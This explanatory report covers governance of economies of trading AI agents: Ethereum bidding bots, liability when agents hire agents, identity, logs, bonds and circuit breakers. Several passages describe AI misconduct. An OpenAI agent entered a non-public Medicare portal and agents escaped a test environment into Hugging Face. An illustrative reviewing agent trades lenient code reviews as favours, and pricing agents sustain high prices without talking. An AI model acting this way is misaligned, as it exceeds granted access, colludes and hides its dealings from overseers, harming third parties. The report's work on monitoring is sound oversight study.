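According to the lessons reprinted by Misunderstood Finance, US exchanges soon began to pause trading in any share in a pilot group for five minutes if its price had moved by 10 percent in the previous five minutes. The pilot covered the S&P 500 from June 2010 and the larger Russell 1000 index from September. Regulators later replaced these pauses with price bands, which prevent a share from trading outside a moving range and pause trading if its price stays at the edge of that range.

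The bands caused more than 1,200 trading pauses on 24 August 2015. Some funds that hold baskets of shares traded far below the value of those shares, partly because traders could not price a fund while the shares it held were paused. In March 2020, the entire US stock market halted for 15 minutes on each of four days. On two of those days, the 12th and the 16th, prices ended well below the level at which the halt began. Halts can interrupt a loop between programs, but they do little to stop a fall that has a real cause, in this case the pandemic.

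Most disturbances end before a person could order a halt. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) report 18,520 cases between 2006 and early 2011 in which a US share price moved more than 0.8 percent in under 1.5 seconds, through at least ten price changes in the same direction. They note that even a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds to see that the king is in check. They attribute the moves to crowds of programs with similar strategies, but price data alone cannot confirm this, since one large order that uses up the offers at several prices would look much the same. Language-model agents are far slower than this, but an agent can write or rent a fast program and let it trade.

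### Bots that bid for a place in line

*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) describes a contest among trading bots on Ethereum, the largest blockchain that can run programs. Nobody designed this contest, whereas an exchange designed the E-mini market and a regulator supervised it. People on Ethereum can trade tokens through a decentralised exchange, a program on the blockchain that carries out swaps. Each trade waits in public view until someone adds it to a block, a batch of transactions that the network processes together. In 2019 miners added a block about every 15 seconds and generally put the transactions with the highest fees first. A bot that saw a profitable trade could therefore copy it, offer a higher fee and have its copy processed first.

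On 15 November 2018, someone offered to buy an obscure token called Free Coin at ten times the market price, apparently because of a typing error. A bot could buy the token cheaply and sell it to this person in a single transaction, which would cancel itself if either half failed. The gain was about 267 dollars. Two bots competed for it by repeatedly raising their fees:

1. The first bid offered 25.10 gwei, the unit of Ethereum fees, for each step of computation.
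2. The other bot entered 1.6 seconds later, and about three hundredths of a second after that it raised its bid to 28.75 gwei.
3. At 4.9 seconds, the first bot offered 134.02 gwei. This bid won, and its operator paid a fee of about 5 dollars.
4. The losing transaction also went into the block and failed, which cost its operator about $1.50.
5. The bots kept bidding for almost nine more seconds and reached 8,856 gwei, probably because news of the block had not reached them.

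Competing trading bots made 85 bids in less than 14 seconds. The blockchain recorded only two of them, so Daian and colleagues had to run their own listening stations on the network to see the rest. Over nine months they collected 708 million observations of such bids. They conservatively estimated that such bots had taken in more than $6 million, counting only risk-free trades on some exchanges.

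This bidding contest comes closer to a shadow economy than most of the behavior documented among language-model agents. Money changed hands, no person approved the individual bids, and the contest had no usable public record until the researchers built their monitors. Even then, the record identified only account addresses. Some users who had lost money through typing errors left public messages asking the bot's unknown owner to return it.

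### Cooperation without a conversation

Bots at first raised their bids by widely varying amounts, but nearly all eventually settled on raises of 12.5 or 15 percent. The most common Ethereum software required a raise of at least 12.5 percent to forward a replacement bid. Small raises save both sides money, because the block arrives at a random moment and the winner pays whatever it has bid by then. Ten raises of 12.5 percent take a bid from 25 to 81 gwei, while ten raises of 70 percent, a step some bots used, take it to about 5,000.

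Daian and colleagues proved that two bots can sustain such restraint without communicating. In their model, the bots take turns making the smallest allowed raise. If one bids too early or too much, the other immediately bids so high that the prize is no longer worth winning. As in the pricing game, this threat deters both from breaking the pattern. Daian and colleagues claim only that the real bots' behaviour moved towards this strategy.

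The convergence may have a simpler explanation than cooperation, since an operator who noticed that large raises were wasteful would cut them to the minimum anyway. The bots themselves probably didn't learn anything either. Nobody planned the contest as a whole, but people wrote each bot's strategy, and some leading bots dropped out when their owners failed to update them.

The researchers also affected the market they were studying. They published a warning about the opportunity in August 2017, and most of the bots that were profitable in 2019 appeared soon afterwards. A tool they released to reduce fees then became essential for bots to compete.

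### From a contest to an organised market

Daian and colleagues used the term "miner extractable value", or MEV, for the money that miners could make by choosing the order of transactions. They worried more about the blockchain than about the bots' victims. If reordering old transactions could earn a miner more than adding new ones, the miner might rewrite part of the ledger, and then no payment would be safely final.

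Developers responded by setting rules for the contest. In 2021, a group called Flashbots opened a private channel through which bots could send sealed bids directly to miners. Bots using it no longer flooded the public network with bids, and losing bidders paid nothing. In September 2022, Ethereum replaced miners with validators, who put up a deposit for the right to add blocks. Software called MEV-Boost then divided the work between specialised builders, who assemble whole blocks and bid to have them used, and validators, who take the best offer when their turn comes. By 2023, about nine in ten new blocks came through this market.

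*Flash Boys 2.0* anticipated the change to sealed bids, because under the new system everyone knows roughly when the next block is due and its maker can take bids privately. The paper also gives a reason to expect an organised market to pass much more of the profit to whoever controls the blocks. In a sealed auction for a prize of one dollar, two equally placed bots must each bid almost the full dollar, since the other could otherwise win by bidding slightly more. In the open contest, the winning bot's median profit was 65 percent of the prize, though this includes trades that no other bot contested.

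The new institutions made the contest less wasteful but did not stop bots from trading at other people's expense. If a purchase is about to push a token's price from $1.00 to $1.05, a bot can still pay to buy just before it and sell just after, so the buyer gets a worse price. Private channels also made losing bids harder for outsiders to see, so researchers had to find new ways to estimate the sums involved. *A Flash(bot) in the Pan* (2022) addresses this problem.

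Language-model agents now trade in this environment. Algithami advises their developers to treat the public queue of waiting transactions as hostile, because bots can profit from reordering transactions without breaking the network's rules. An agent that buys data for a cent over x402 gives bots little to exploit, since the signed payment fixes both the amount and the recipient. An agent that swaps tokens on a decentralised exchange is more exposed, and if it misplaces a decimal point, a bot may take the money within seconds.

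## Where law and oversight stop

People who lost money to Ethereum's trading bots could do little more than post a public message asking a bot's unknown owner to return it. Businesses that let their agents hire other agents may end up in a similar position. The law generally holds a person or company responsible for what a program does, but whoever suffers a loss must first find them.

### One job and three agents

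Suppose a shelf maker in Ohio sells to Germany and needs its assembly instructions in German. Its buying agent has a weekly budget of $1,000 and can hire other agents without asking. It picks a translation agent that charges $400 and is known only by its wallet address. The translation agent translates the instructions, then pays a layout agent $90 to arrange the tables and convert the weights to metric units. The layout agent's operator lives in another country.

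The buying agent loses its connection before the payment confirmation arrives, treats the order as failed and places it again. The translation agent delivers the same text twice and keeps 800 dollars. The layout agent changes the unit on the load limit but not the number, so the instructions give a limit of 50 kilograms for a shelf that holds 50 pounds (about 23 kilograms). A shelf collapses and injures a customer in Hamburg.

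| Link in the chain | Who has a record | Who can be identified | Who is responsible on paper | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and shelf maker | Both | The shelf maker | The shelf maker | German courts and product-safety authorities |
| Buying agent and translation agent | The shelf maker; the blockchain shows both payments | The shelf maker, but only a wallet on the other side | Whoever uses the translation agent | A US court, once it has a name; the token's issuer could freeze the money |
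| Translation agent and layout agent | Perhaps the two operators; the blockchain shows one payment | Possibly nobody | Whoever uses the layout agent | Authorities in a country that the shelf maker can't name |

The shelf maker can discover the double payment because its logs contain both orders. But it does not know that the layout agent exists, and nothing on the blockchain links the 90-dollar payment to shelves. Unless the translation agent's operator kept a log, the hiring of the layout agent meets all three tests for a shadow economy, even though nobody tried to hide it and it may have been legal.

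### Contracts that no person read

Both hirings are probably valid contracts. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing. A federal law of 2000 has a similar effect if the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. The state law also lets an individual undo some mistakes they make while dealing with a program, such as ordering 100 items instead of 10. This does not help the shelf maker, because its own program made the mistake.

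UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, has written a Model Law on Automated Contracting for countries to adopt. The concern behind it, according to an UNCITRAL working paper, is that people may be unable to explain what an AI system did or trace its output to anyone's will. Under the model law, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it. The parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions, for example by accepting the rules of a marketplace. Without such an agreement, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected.

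It may not be obvious who that person is. The translation agent might have a developer who set it up, a customer who rents it and a company that collects the fees. UNCITRAL's official guide suggests looking for the person with the strongest link to the action, based on factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. That person does not need to have known about each operation. A judge could apply these factors sensibly, but the shelf maker has only a wallet address and knows none of these facts.

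An optional article of the model law would prevent the translation agent's user from relying on the second order if the shelf maker could not reasonably have expected it and the user knew, or had good reason to know, that the shelf maker did not expect it. Programs often retry after losing a connection, so a court might decide that the shelf maker should have expected a repeat order. Two identical orders within minutes strongly suggested a mistake, but the translation agent's user may have been asleep when they arrived. UNCITRAL considered a rule for judging what a person "knows" through an automated system, for instance based on the system's design, but left the question to judges.

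Singapore's highest court dealt with a related question in 2020, in *Quoine v B2C2*. After a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. Most of the judges looked at what the program's author had known when writing it and up to the time of the trades. They found no knowledge of a mistake and held that the exchange should not have reversed the trades. Because the program followed fixed rules, its author could work out in advance what it would do, but someone who deploys a language model often can't do the same.

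Businesses can avoid some of this uncertainty by agreeing on terms first. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard clauses, though the European Law Institute has not yet approved them. These would suit two companies that know each other and want their agents to place orders, but would be less useful to a shelf maker whose agent found the translation agent a minute before hiring it.

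### Who pays for the wrong number

UNCITRAL treats attribution (deciding whose action it was) as a preliminary step and leaves liability to other law. But it starts from the principle that a business using an automated system bears the risk of what the system produces. Under this principle, the shelf maker would compensate the customer, then claim from the translation agent's user, who would claim from the layout agent's user. In practice, the claims stop at the first anonymous wallet, so the shelf maker bears the whole loss.

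The injured customer is in a much better position, because European product liability law lets an injured person claim from a manufacturer or importer without proving carelessness. A new EU directive extends these rules to software, for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim under it for injuries and damage to private property, but companies can't claim for lost business, so the shelf maker couldn't use it to recover the cost of reprinting the instructions. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI.

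The shelf maker might instead bring a claim against the company that developed the layout agent's language model. Several proposals in the US Congress would make such claims easier. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* describes the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from September 2025 that would treat AI systems as products. Developers could be liable for defective designs, missing warnings and broken promises, in some cases even if they were not at fault. A company that deployed the system could ask to be dropped from a case if the developer was available, solvent and within the court's jurisdiction.

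A draft bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would cover financial harm and make developers and deployers jointly liable where both contributed, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). The injured party could then generally recover the full amount from whichever of them it could find.

The newest proposal is a draft of the SAFE AI Act from three members of the House of Representatives. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The draft seems to cover a government whose website an agent broke into. It less clearly covers the customer in Hamburg, because a wrong number in a table is a mistake and not obviously an action against anyone. Most of the draft's measures would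 take effect only after 18 months.

Developers are usually easier to find than operators and can test a model before anyone uses it, which is a good reason to make them share the liability. But the shelf maker cannot tell from a wallet address which model an agent runs on, so it would not know which developer to sue. Even if it found out, the developer could argue that the operator had given the model poor instructions, and only the operator would have the logs needed to check that claim.

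### Where identity checks end

The shelf maker needs to find out who controls the translation agent's wallet. Exchanges that swap stablecoins for ordinary money generally have to identify their customers, under standards from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental anti-money-laundering body. If the wallet's owner cashes out through a licensed exchange, the exchange should know the owner's name, and a court or the police could ask for it.

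These duties apply to businesses that handle transfers for other people. FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) explains that payments between two people who control their own wallets are not explicitly subject to money-laundering controls, with some exceptions such as sanctions. Companies that only provide wallet software are also exempt. An agent that controls its own key could therefore earn stablecoins from one agent and spend them on another without using any business that must ask for a name. FATF has little data on how often people buy goods and services this way and wants countries to monitor it.

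It is debatable whether an x402 facilitator has these duties, because it submits transfers for other people but never controls their money.

A stablecoin's issuer has more power than either the buyer or the seller. It can see every payment in its token on the blockchain and can often freeze the tokens at a particular address without knowing who owns them. The shelf maker could seek a court order for a freeze. That would stop the money from moving, but it would not identify the owner or prove the claim, and the legal costs would be far out of proportion to the 400 dollars. Freezing can also drive users elsewhere. FATF suggests that freezes in mid-2025 may encourage sanctioned users in Iran to switch to stablecoins that nobody can freeze.

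Enforcement is patchy even where the duties clearly apply. FATF's Travel Rule requires exchanges and similar businesses to pass on the names of the sender and recipient with each transfer. In a survey by FATF (2026), 83 percent of the jurisdictions that responded had passed laws to implement the rule, but almost half of those had not yet acted to supervise or enforce it.

Decentralised finance, in which programs on a blockchain provide financial services, gives some idea of how authorities might cope with agents whose owners are hidden. FATF's standards apply to such a service only if somebody controls it, but they apply even when the authorities can't readily work out who that is. Of 142 jurisdictions, 44 told FATF that their measures to reduce risk covered decentralised services, but only four required a licence or registration, and only two had licensed or registered one. A rule that covers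 hidden controllers achieves little until an authority finds them, and the same would be true of the translation agent.

### Authorisation without an instruction

Payment law has a related problem with the shelf maker's own agent. Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff note, point out that most payment rules require a payment to be traceable to an authorised instruction. The instruction must come from the account holder or someone the law recognises as acting for them. The shelf maker set a budget but never gave an instruction to pay 400 dollars twice. An auditor who asked who authorised the second payment would find only that the shelf maker had authorised the agent to make payments of this general kind.

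Davidovic and Tourpe think the law will need a broader idea of authorisation, based on permissions whose limits others can check. They also try to work out who would bear the consequences of each kind of failure. Unexpected payments would mostly hurt account holders, while payment companies would have to deal with the disputes. If nobody can trace a payment to a valid permission, payment companies may become liable, users may be unable to settle their disputes, and courts and regulators will have to deal with the legal uncertainty. Davidovic and Tourpe describe the use of agents in payments as still limited, and their note gives their own views, not the IMF's official position.

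Most of this analysis assumes that a payment company is involved, but there may not be one when an agent pays from its own wallet. The shelf maker could then complain only to the translation agent's owner, who is unknown.

Singapore's 2026 framework, as Davidovic and Tourpe describe it, advises organisations that use agents to choose suitable tasks, limit what an agent can do and reach, and require human approval at important points. A shelf maker that followed this advice might have had a person check the load limits before printing, which could have prevented the injury. The advice would not have helped the shelf maker identify the translation agent's owner. Davidovic and Tourpe also cite a Bank of England warning that delays from human approval could make it harder for firms to have enough cash available when payments fall due.

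### Refunds, tax and price-fixing

The shelf maker is a business, so most consumer protection law does not apply to its purchase. If a private customer's shopping agent had ordered twice and paid by card, the customer could usually dispute the extra charge through the bank, but with x402 there would be no bank to ask for a refund.

US rules on electronic transfers from bank accounts are less clear for agents. They limit a consumer's loss from unauthorised transfers, often to 50 dollars if the consumer promptly reports a lost or stolen card. But a transfer generally counts as authorised if the consumer gave account access to the person who made it. That makes sense for a relative who borrows a card and spends too much, but it is unclear how the rule applies to an agent, which is not a person and may have misunderstood its task. Davidovic and Tourpe see a similar difficulty in payment regulation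 generally, because an agent's error is not clearly either "unauthorised use" or "user negligence".

An agent does not pay tax on its earnings. The translation agent's income belongs to its owner, who owes any tax due even though a program did the work. The tax office still has to connect the money with the owner. US businesses must report many payments for services once they exceed a yearly threshold, which has been 2,000 dollars since 2026. To do so, they need the recipient's tax number, which a wallet address doesn't provide. An owner who spread the work over ten wallets might also look to customers like ten recipients, each paid less than the threshold. The new international reporting rules for crypto-assets put the main duty on exchanges and similar services, so, like the money-laundering controls, they can miss payments that bypass those services.

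Competition law has a different problem, because it usually requires some form of agreement. Suppose the buying agent had asked three translation agents for quotes, and all three had quoted 400 dollars when the competitive price was 300. European law forbids firms to restrict competition through agreements or "concerted practices", and US law forbids contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade. Sellers who only watch each other's prices and adjust their own do not normally break these rules. If the three agents had exchanged messages about their prices, an authority could investigate those messages as possible evidence of an agreement. But the pricing experiments and the evidence from German petrol stations suggest that programs can keep prices high without communicating, and each operator could then truthfully deny any agreement.

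Tran and Yu's method of forcing a price cut and watching for punishment could help economists recognise such behaviour. It might not satisfy a court, since a seller may match price cuts without any agreement to do so.

Competition law is even less useful against favours inside a company. In the case of the lenient code review, the scheduling agent and the reviewing agent work for the same firm, which can't form a cartel with itself. For the same reason, their swap isn't an enforceable contract. If the poor review lets a fault through and a customer loses money, the firm may be liable, but neither the firm nor the customer would have reason to look for a trade between the agents.

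### Whether existing law is enough

One view is that the law needs little change, because every agent was deployed by somebody. UNCITRAL describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own, and drafted its model law on the assumption that existing rules can deal with unexpected results. Companies cannot escape a legal duty by using an automated system to carry it out. A Canadian tribunal took a similar line in 2024, when it rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed.

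Defenders of existing law can also point out that anonymous traders are an old problem. Someone who pays a stranger in cash to repair a roof may be unable to find them if the repair fails. If the law leaves this loss with the customer, the customer has a reason to choose a roofer with a name and address next time. The shelf maker could likewise restrict its agent to sellers it can identify. Making agents legally responsible for themselves could leave victims worse off, because an operator could let its agent be liable while keeping the agent's wallet nearly empty.

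This is a good answer to the shelf maker's complaint about its own losses, but it is less satisfactory for people who never chose to deal with an agent. The customer in Hamburg can get compensation only because an identifiable company sold the shelf. If the seller had also been an agent with nothing but a wallet, the customer might have had a valid claim but no identifiable person or company to bring it against.

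The opposing view is that existing rules fail when no one can find the principal, or when the principal could not have foreseen what the agent would do. Davidovic and Tourpe argue that current liability rules assume human intent and direct causation, which become unclear when an agent decides for itself. An outsider who sued the layout agent's operator for negligence would have to show that the operator had been careless, and might well lose if the operator had tested the agent on 10,000 conversions without an error.

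Lack of foresight matters less between the parties to a contract. If the layout agent's user promised a correct table, a wrong one breaks the promise, however carefully the user tested the agent. This gap in foresight therefore mostly affects people outside the contract, and lawmakers could close it by making developers or operators liable without fault, as some of the American proposals would. They can't close the identity gap this way, because stricter liability doesn't help when nobody can find the person responsible.

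Some American lawmakers have also begun to address identity. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the planned Stop Rogue AI Act, which would ask a federal standards agency for guidelines on tracking agents and verifying who built them. Knowing who built the agent would help with a claim against the developer, but the shelf maker would still need to know who was using the agent.

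### How late overseers find out

An incident in Australia shows that an overseer may learn of an agent's actions very late, even when the operator is a well-known company. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the non-public part of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that the government released to parliament to reconstruct most of what followed. The final date comes from Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

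| Date in Australia | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
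| 24 September | The government makes it public | 97 |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives a delay one day longer, probably because it counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email.

It may be that nobody at OpenAI knew about the breach for about the first two-thirds of the delay before the email. The company found it in a review of past activity that covered billions of agent runs. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, a law requiring notice within three days of discovery would have shortened the delay by about 26 days, but the government would still have waited almost two months. OpenAI told the government it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

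The Australian government was also slow. Its own systems had not detected the breach, and Cyprus Mail reports that an official investigation will examine why. OpenAI sent its email to a public tip address that staff checked once a day. After staff opened the email, the news took another eight days to reach the prime minister's office.

Voluntary public reports would not have alerted the government sooner. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six cases. Tom's Hardware notes that the Medicare breach did not appear to be among them. The framework sets a slower reporting process for incidents that affect outsiders, so that the affected organisation has time to fix the weakness. The public may therefore hear about these incidents last.

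OpenAI said that its models had taken actions it did not intend, and that it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. Australia set up a taskforce to consider whether anyone had committed a crime and whether the law was adequate, ITPro reports. Computer intrusion is illegal in Australia, but serious crimes usually require that a person intended the act or knowingly took a risk. So even when nobody disputes whose agent it was, as in this case, it may still be unclear whether anyone foresaw what it would do. According to Information Age, the incident has strengthened the government's case for a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.

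In July, OpenAI admitted that its agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both incidents are evidence that agents can exceed their instructions, but not of a shadow economy, because neither involved agents trading with one another.

They do suggest that one would be hard to discover. OpenAI took weeks to notice that an agent had entered a government website, even though it had a security team, records of its agents' activity and a reputation to protect. The layout agent's operator may have none of these. Nobody has much reason to look for a 90-dollar payment unless the injured customer's lawyer asks where the load limit came from.

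## Ways to observe and govern agent economies

The injured customer's lawyer could probably have traced the wrong load limit within days if every agent in the shelf maker's chain had carried an identity that others could check and every operator had kept a log. Researchers have proposed both measures, along with many ways to restrict what agents can do. Hardly anyone has tried these measures on agents that trade with each other, so most of the evidence comes from related cases, such as stock exchanges and teams of coding agents.

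### Identifiers and registries

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes IDs that lead investigators to information about an AI system, much as an aircraft's tail number leads them to its maintenance records and past incidents. Each ID combines a unique identifier with attributes such as the company that runs the system, its safety certificates and earlier incidents. The ID belongs to an instance, roughly one user's session, because the same model can behave very differently in different sessions. If an agent starts other agents, their IDs can link back to it.

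The shelf maker could rely on the translation agent's ID only if the ID arrived unaltered, came from the organisation named as its author, and belonged to the agent presenting it, and if the shelf maker trusted that author. Encryption and digital signatures can meet the first two conditions. The third is harder to meet because a dishonest operator could copy a reputable translator's ID, so Chan and colleagues suggest binding the ID cryptographically to the agent's output. No technique can meet the fourth condition.

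An ID of this kind need not name a person. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls the missing step "identity binding", in which someone verifies the legal identity of a person or company and links it to the agent, much as a vehicle registry links a licence plate to a driver. With identity binding, the shelf maker would have had someone to sue. Moltbook's account names had no reliable link to a verified legal identity.

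*AI Identity* (2026) describes credentials that name both the agent and its owner, so that each delegation can be traced to a human principal. The survey notes that behaviour cannot identify an agent, because the same prompt may lead it to act differently each time. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) therefore treats an agent's code as part of its identity. The operator confirms their identity biometrically, and a cryptographic proof shows that the code has not been replaced.

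*Binding Agent ID* presents a working prototype, which is good evidence that such checks are technically possible. It is weaker evidence that they would identify the right person, since a criminal can pay someone else to register. If the program calls a language model on another company's server, verifying the program's code does not by itself prove which model answered.

Adoption is a bigger obstacle. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Web 4.0* that only 2 of 13 Ethereum standards written directly for AI agents were final, although developers already use many drafts. An ID also helps only if the other side asks for it. Even if the shelf maker had demanded one from the translation agent, it would have known nothing about the layout agent unless the translation agent had demanded one from the layout agent.

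Chan, Kolt and colleagues recommend limited trials in which, for example, a payment service slows down requests from agents without IDs but still serves them. They point to HTTPS, the secure form of web connection, which became normal without a central enforcer because browsers and search engines favoured it.

### What a log can prove

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording every agent's transactions and decisions in a log that nobody can change without detection. Each entry contains a short fingerprint calculated from the entry before it. If an agent's operator changed entry 40 after an accident, the fingerprint in entry 41 would no longer match. The operator could also recalculate all the later fingerprints, so someone else has to hold a copy of at least one of the originals.

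This protects entries from later changes, but it cannot correct entries that were false when written or add missing ones. Algithami proposes adding a "policy decision record", which would document how the agent's rules applied to a transaction. An auditor could then see which rule had allowed the shelf maker's second payment of 400 dollars, though the record would not show whether the rule was sensible.

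In the case of the lenient code review, the company's logs already contain both halves of the exchange, but the company needs a way to connect them. Suppose the reviewing agent normally rejects 20 percent of code changes but rejects only 8 of 100 from the scheduling agent. Chance alone would produce a number that low about once in 1,000 times. The scheduling agent might write better code, so the company could plant identical faults in changes from several agents and see which ones the reviewer lets through. If the reviewer's leniency rises and falls with its place in the queue, a favour becomes the more likely explanation.

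However, someone has to make the comparison. OpenAI had records of its agent's visit to the Medicare portal but took weeks to find them.

### Estimating what nobody recorded

Economists face a similar problem when people hide income, and often estimate the hidden amount from something those people still use. One method uses cash holdings, assuming that people pay for undeclared work in cash. The economist Vito Tanzi used a version of it for the United States in the early 1980s. A statistical model relates cash holdings to incomes, interest rates and taxes, then predicts how much cash people would hold if taxes were very low.

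Suppose people hold 100 billion dollars in cash and the model predicts 80 billion. If each of the extra 20 billion dollars is spent five times a year, the estimate of the hidden economy is 100 billion dollars a year. The estimate depends heavily on that factor of five, which economists usually take from the official economy. It also includes cash that people hold abroad or save at home, unless economists subtract it.

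Another method estimates hidden output from electricity use. It assumes that total output, declared or not, grows or shrinks at about the same rate as electricity use. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, 10 of them hidden, and then electricity use falls by 15 percent and official output by 30 percent. Total output is now estimated at 85 units and official output is 63, so 22 units are hidden, about a quarter of the total. The estimate fails if factories become more efficient or if hidden work, such as childcare, uses little power.

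Computing use is an unreliable measure of trade between agents. They can't negotiate without it, but the amount they use bears no stable relation to the value of a trade. Two agents might use as much computing to settle a one-cent purchase as a 10,000-dollar one, and Moltbook's agents used it to write millions of posts that involved little exchange. A hidden favour can reduce computing use, because a lighter code review takes less work than a careful one. An outside observer would also miss models that people run on their own machines.

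The method looks more promising inside one company. Suppose the company pays for 10 million tokens (the units of text that models read and write) a day, and its logged tasks account for 9.7 million. The other 300,000 could be failed attempts or unlogged conversations between agents. If the gap normally varies between 200,000 and 400,000, it is not evidence of anything unusual. A jump to 2 million would justify a closer look, though the company still would not know what the agents had been doing.

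### Privacy and the registrar's power

Payments on a blockchain are public, so a public register of wallet owners would expose a company's purchases to its competitors. Competitors could see, for instance, that the company had started buying freight prices from a new supplier. Chan, Wei and colleagues stress that identity binding doesn't require public names. A trusted intermediary could keep the names and release one for legal action, or confirm only that a real person is responsible for the agent.

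Tomašev and colleagues favour zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. An agent could prove that it can afford a purchase without disclosing its full budget, which a seller might otherwise use to raise the price. They also want to make it hard for observers to link an agent's transactions. That would protect honest users, but complete privacy would also hide fake trade. Ling and colleagues could detect money moving in circles only because they could link wallets.

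An authority could be allowed to link transactions when it has good reason, but it would then need supervision itself. Whoever can cancel an agent's ID can shut a business out of the market, and a registrar that also ran a marketplace would have a reason to be stricter with rivals. *Distributional AGI Safety* warns that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture central infrastructure and disable its safeguards or use them as weapons. One protection would be to have separate organisations store names and decide on cancellations, with an independent appeal. A single store of names is also a target for thieves, and a young platform can guard its records badly, as Moltbook's open database showed.

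### Spending limits and mandates

A spending limit is the simplest control to understand and probably the easiest to enforce. Before the wallet signs a payment, its software checks the amount, recipient and time against the owner's rules. Xia and colleagues describe this check as a function that takes the agent, the proposed transaction and the current state of the blockchain, and returns "allow" or "deny". The same 20-dollar payment may therefore pass in the morning and fail in the afternoon if the agent has since spent its budget or its temporary key has expired.

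A spending limit caps the loss if the check works. An agent limited to 50 dollars a day can waste at most 1,500 dollars in 30 days. The shelf maker's limit of 1,000 dollars a week did not prevent the double order, which cost 800 dollars. A rule against paying twice for the same job would have caught it. Neither rule would have caught the wrong load limit or a favour that involves no payment.

Limits can also fail if they apply to each wallet separately, because an operator with ten wallets has ten limits. An agent that can create wallets may be able to escape its limit altogether. The software also adds risks. Xia and colleagues cite a security analysis which found that combining two Ethereum standards for programmable accounts allows attacks that neither standard allows alone.

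Signed mandates, such as those in Google's AP2, address disputes about permission because they can prove that a customer authorised a certain basket or set of conditions. But a valid mandate with badly chosen conditions still leads to a bad purchase. Chan, Wei and colleagues also propose rollbacks, which would void or undo an agent's action after a mistake. Rollbacks are useful even if few companies adopt them. However, a final blockchain payment can't be reversed, so the money would have to wait in escrow while the buyer checks the work.

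### Bonds for agents without a name

*Distributional AGI Safety* suggests that agents deposit a bond before they take on work with serious consequences. An independent AI overseer would judge complaints, and a program on the blockchain would return the bond or pay it to the injured party or an insurance pool. This would help the shelf maker even if it never learned who owned the translation agent.

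The bond has to be large enough to deter cheating. If the translation agent's owner can gain 400 dollars by keeping a duplicate payment, and the chance of losing the bond is one in four, the bond must exceed 1,600 dollars. For misconduct that almost nobody detects, such as a lenient code review, no realistic bond would be enough. Large bonds also exclude honest operators with little money.

In *Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?*, Chaffer (2025) bases a full governance system on this idea. Each agent would hold a token that records its conduct and cannot be sold. It would pledge the token to get access to risky work and lose part of it for misconduct, and human panels could review disputed penalties. To stop rich operators from taking over, Chaffer would cap the stake behind any one participant's votes. But an operator could avoid the cap by splitting one agent into many, unless someone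 knows that they all have the same owner. Chaffer also suggests that an agent could lease its safety-certified token to others, which would let careless agents benefit from another agent's record. Chaffer acknowledges that the proposal is purely theoretical.

### A separate currency and other barriers

Tomašev and colleagues discuss a currency that only agents would use, with controls on exchanging it for dollars. The controls are meant to lower permeability, so that a crash among agents does less damage to the wider economy. Suppose agents hold credits worth 10 million dollars, but the exchange converts at most 100,000 dollars' worth a day. If the agents panic and try to sell everything, the effect on ordinary markets is spread over at least 100 days instead of minutes.

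The barrier would not protect a company that had counted its credits as savings, or prevent harm that spreads in other ways. The shelf, for example, would still collapse if the agents had paid each other in credits. Agents with stablecoin wallets would have little reason to accept a less useful currency unless the law or a large platform required it. People could also trade credits for dollars privately, as they already do with some online game currencies.

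A separate currency might also make access fairer. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same number of credits, so that agents could bid for shared computing time on equal terms. Differences in skill would remain, though. In Project Deal, agents had equal budgets, but those running the stronger model still got better prices.

*Distributional AGI Safety* extends the barrier from money to everything that enters or leaves a closed market where agents work. Agents would reach outside data only through approved connections and wait for a person's approval before an action affected the real world. Tomašev and colleagues say this design has a "leakage problem", because the market is useful only if it affects the outside world, and every useful connection is also a way for harm to escape. They also concede that agents could produce more requests than people could properly check. A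 company that buys freight prices several hundred times an hour would either turn off the approval step or approve requests without reading them.

### Trading halts

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes circuit breakers that would react when, for example, transactions between agents suddenly rise or one group captures scarce resources. They might start by raising fees or slowing connections for a few agents, and escalate to pausing all non-essential activity. Trading would resume after someone had worked out what went wrong.

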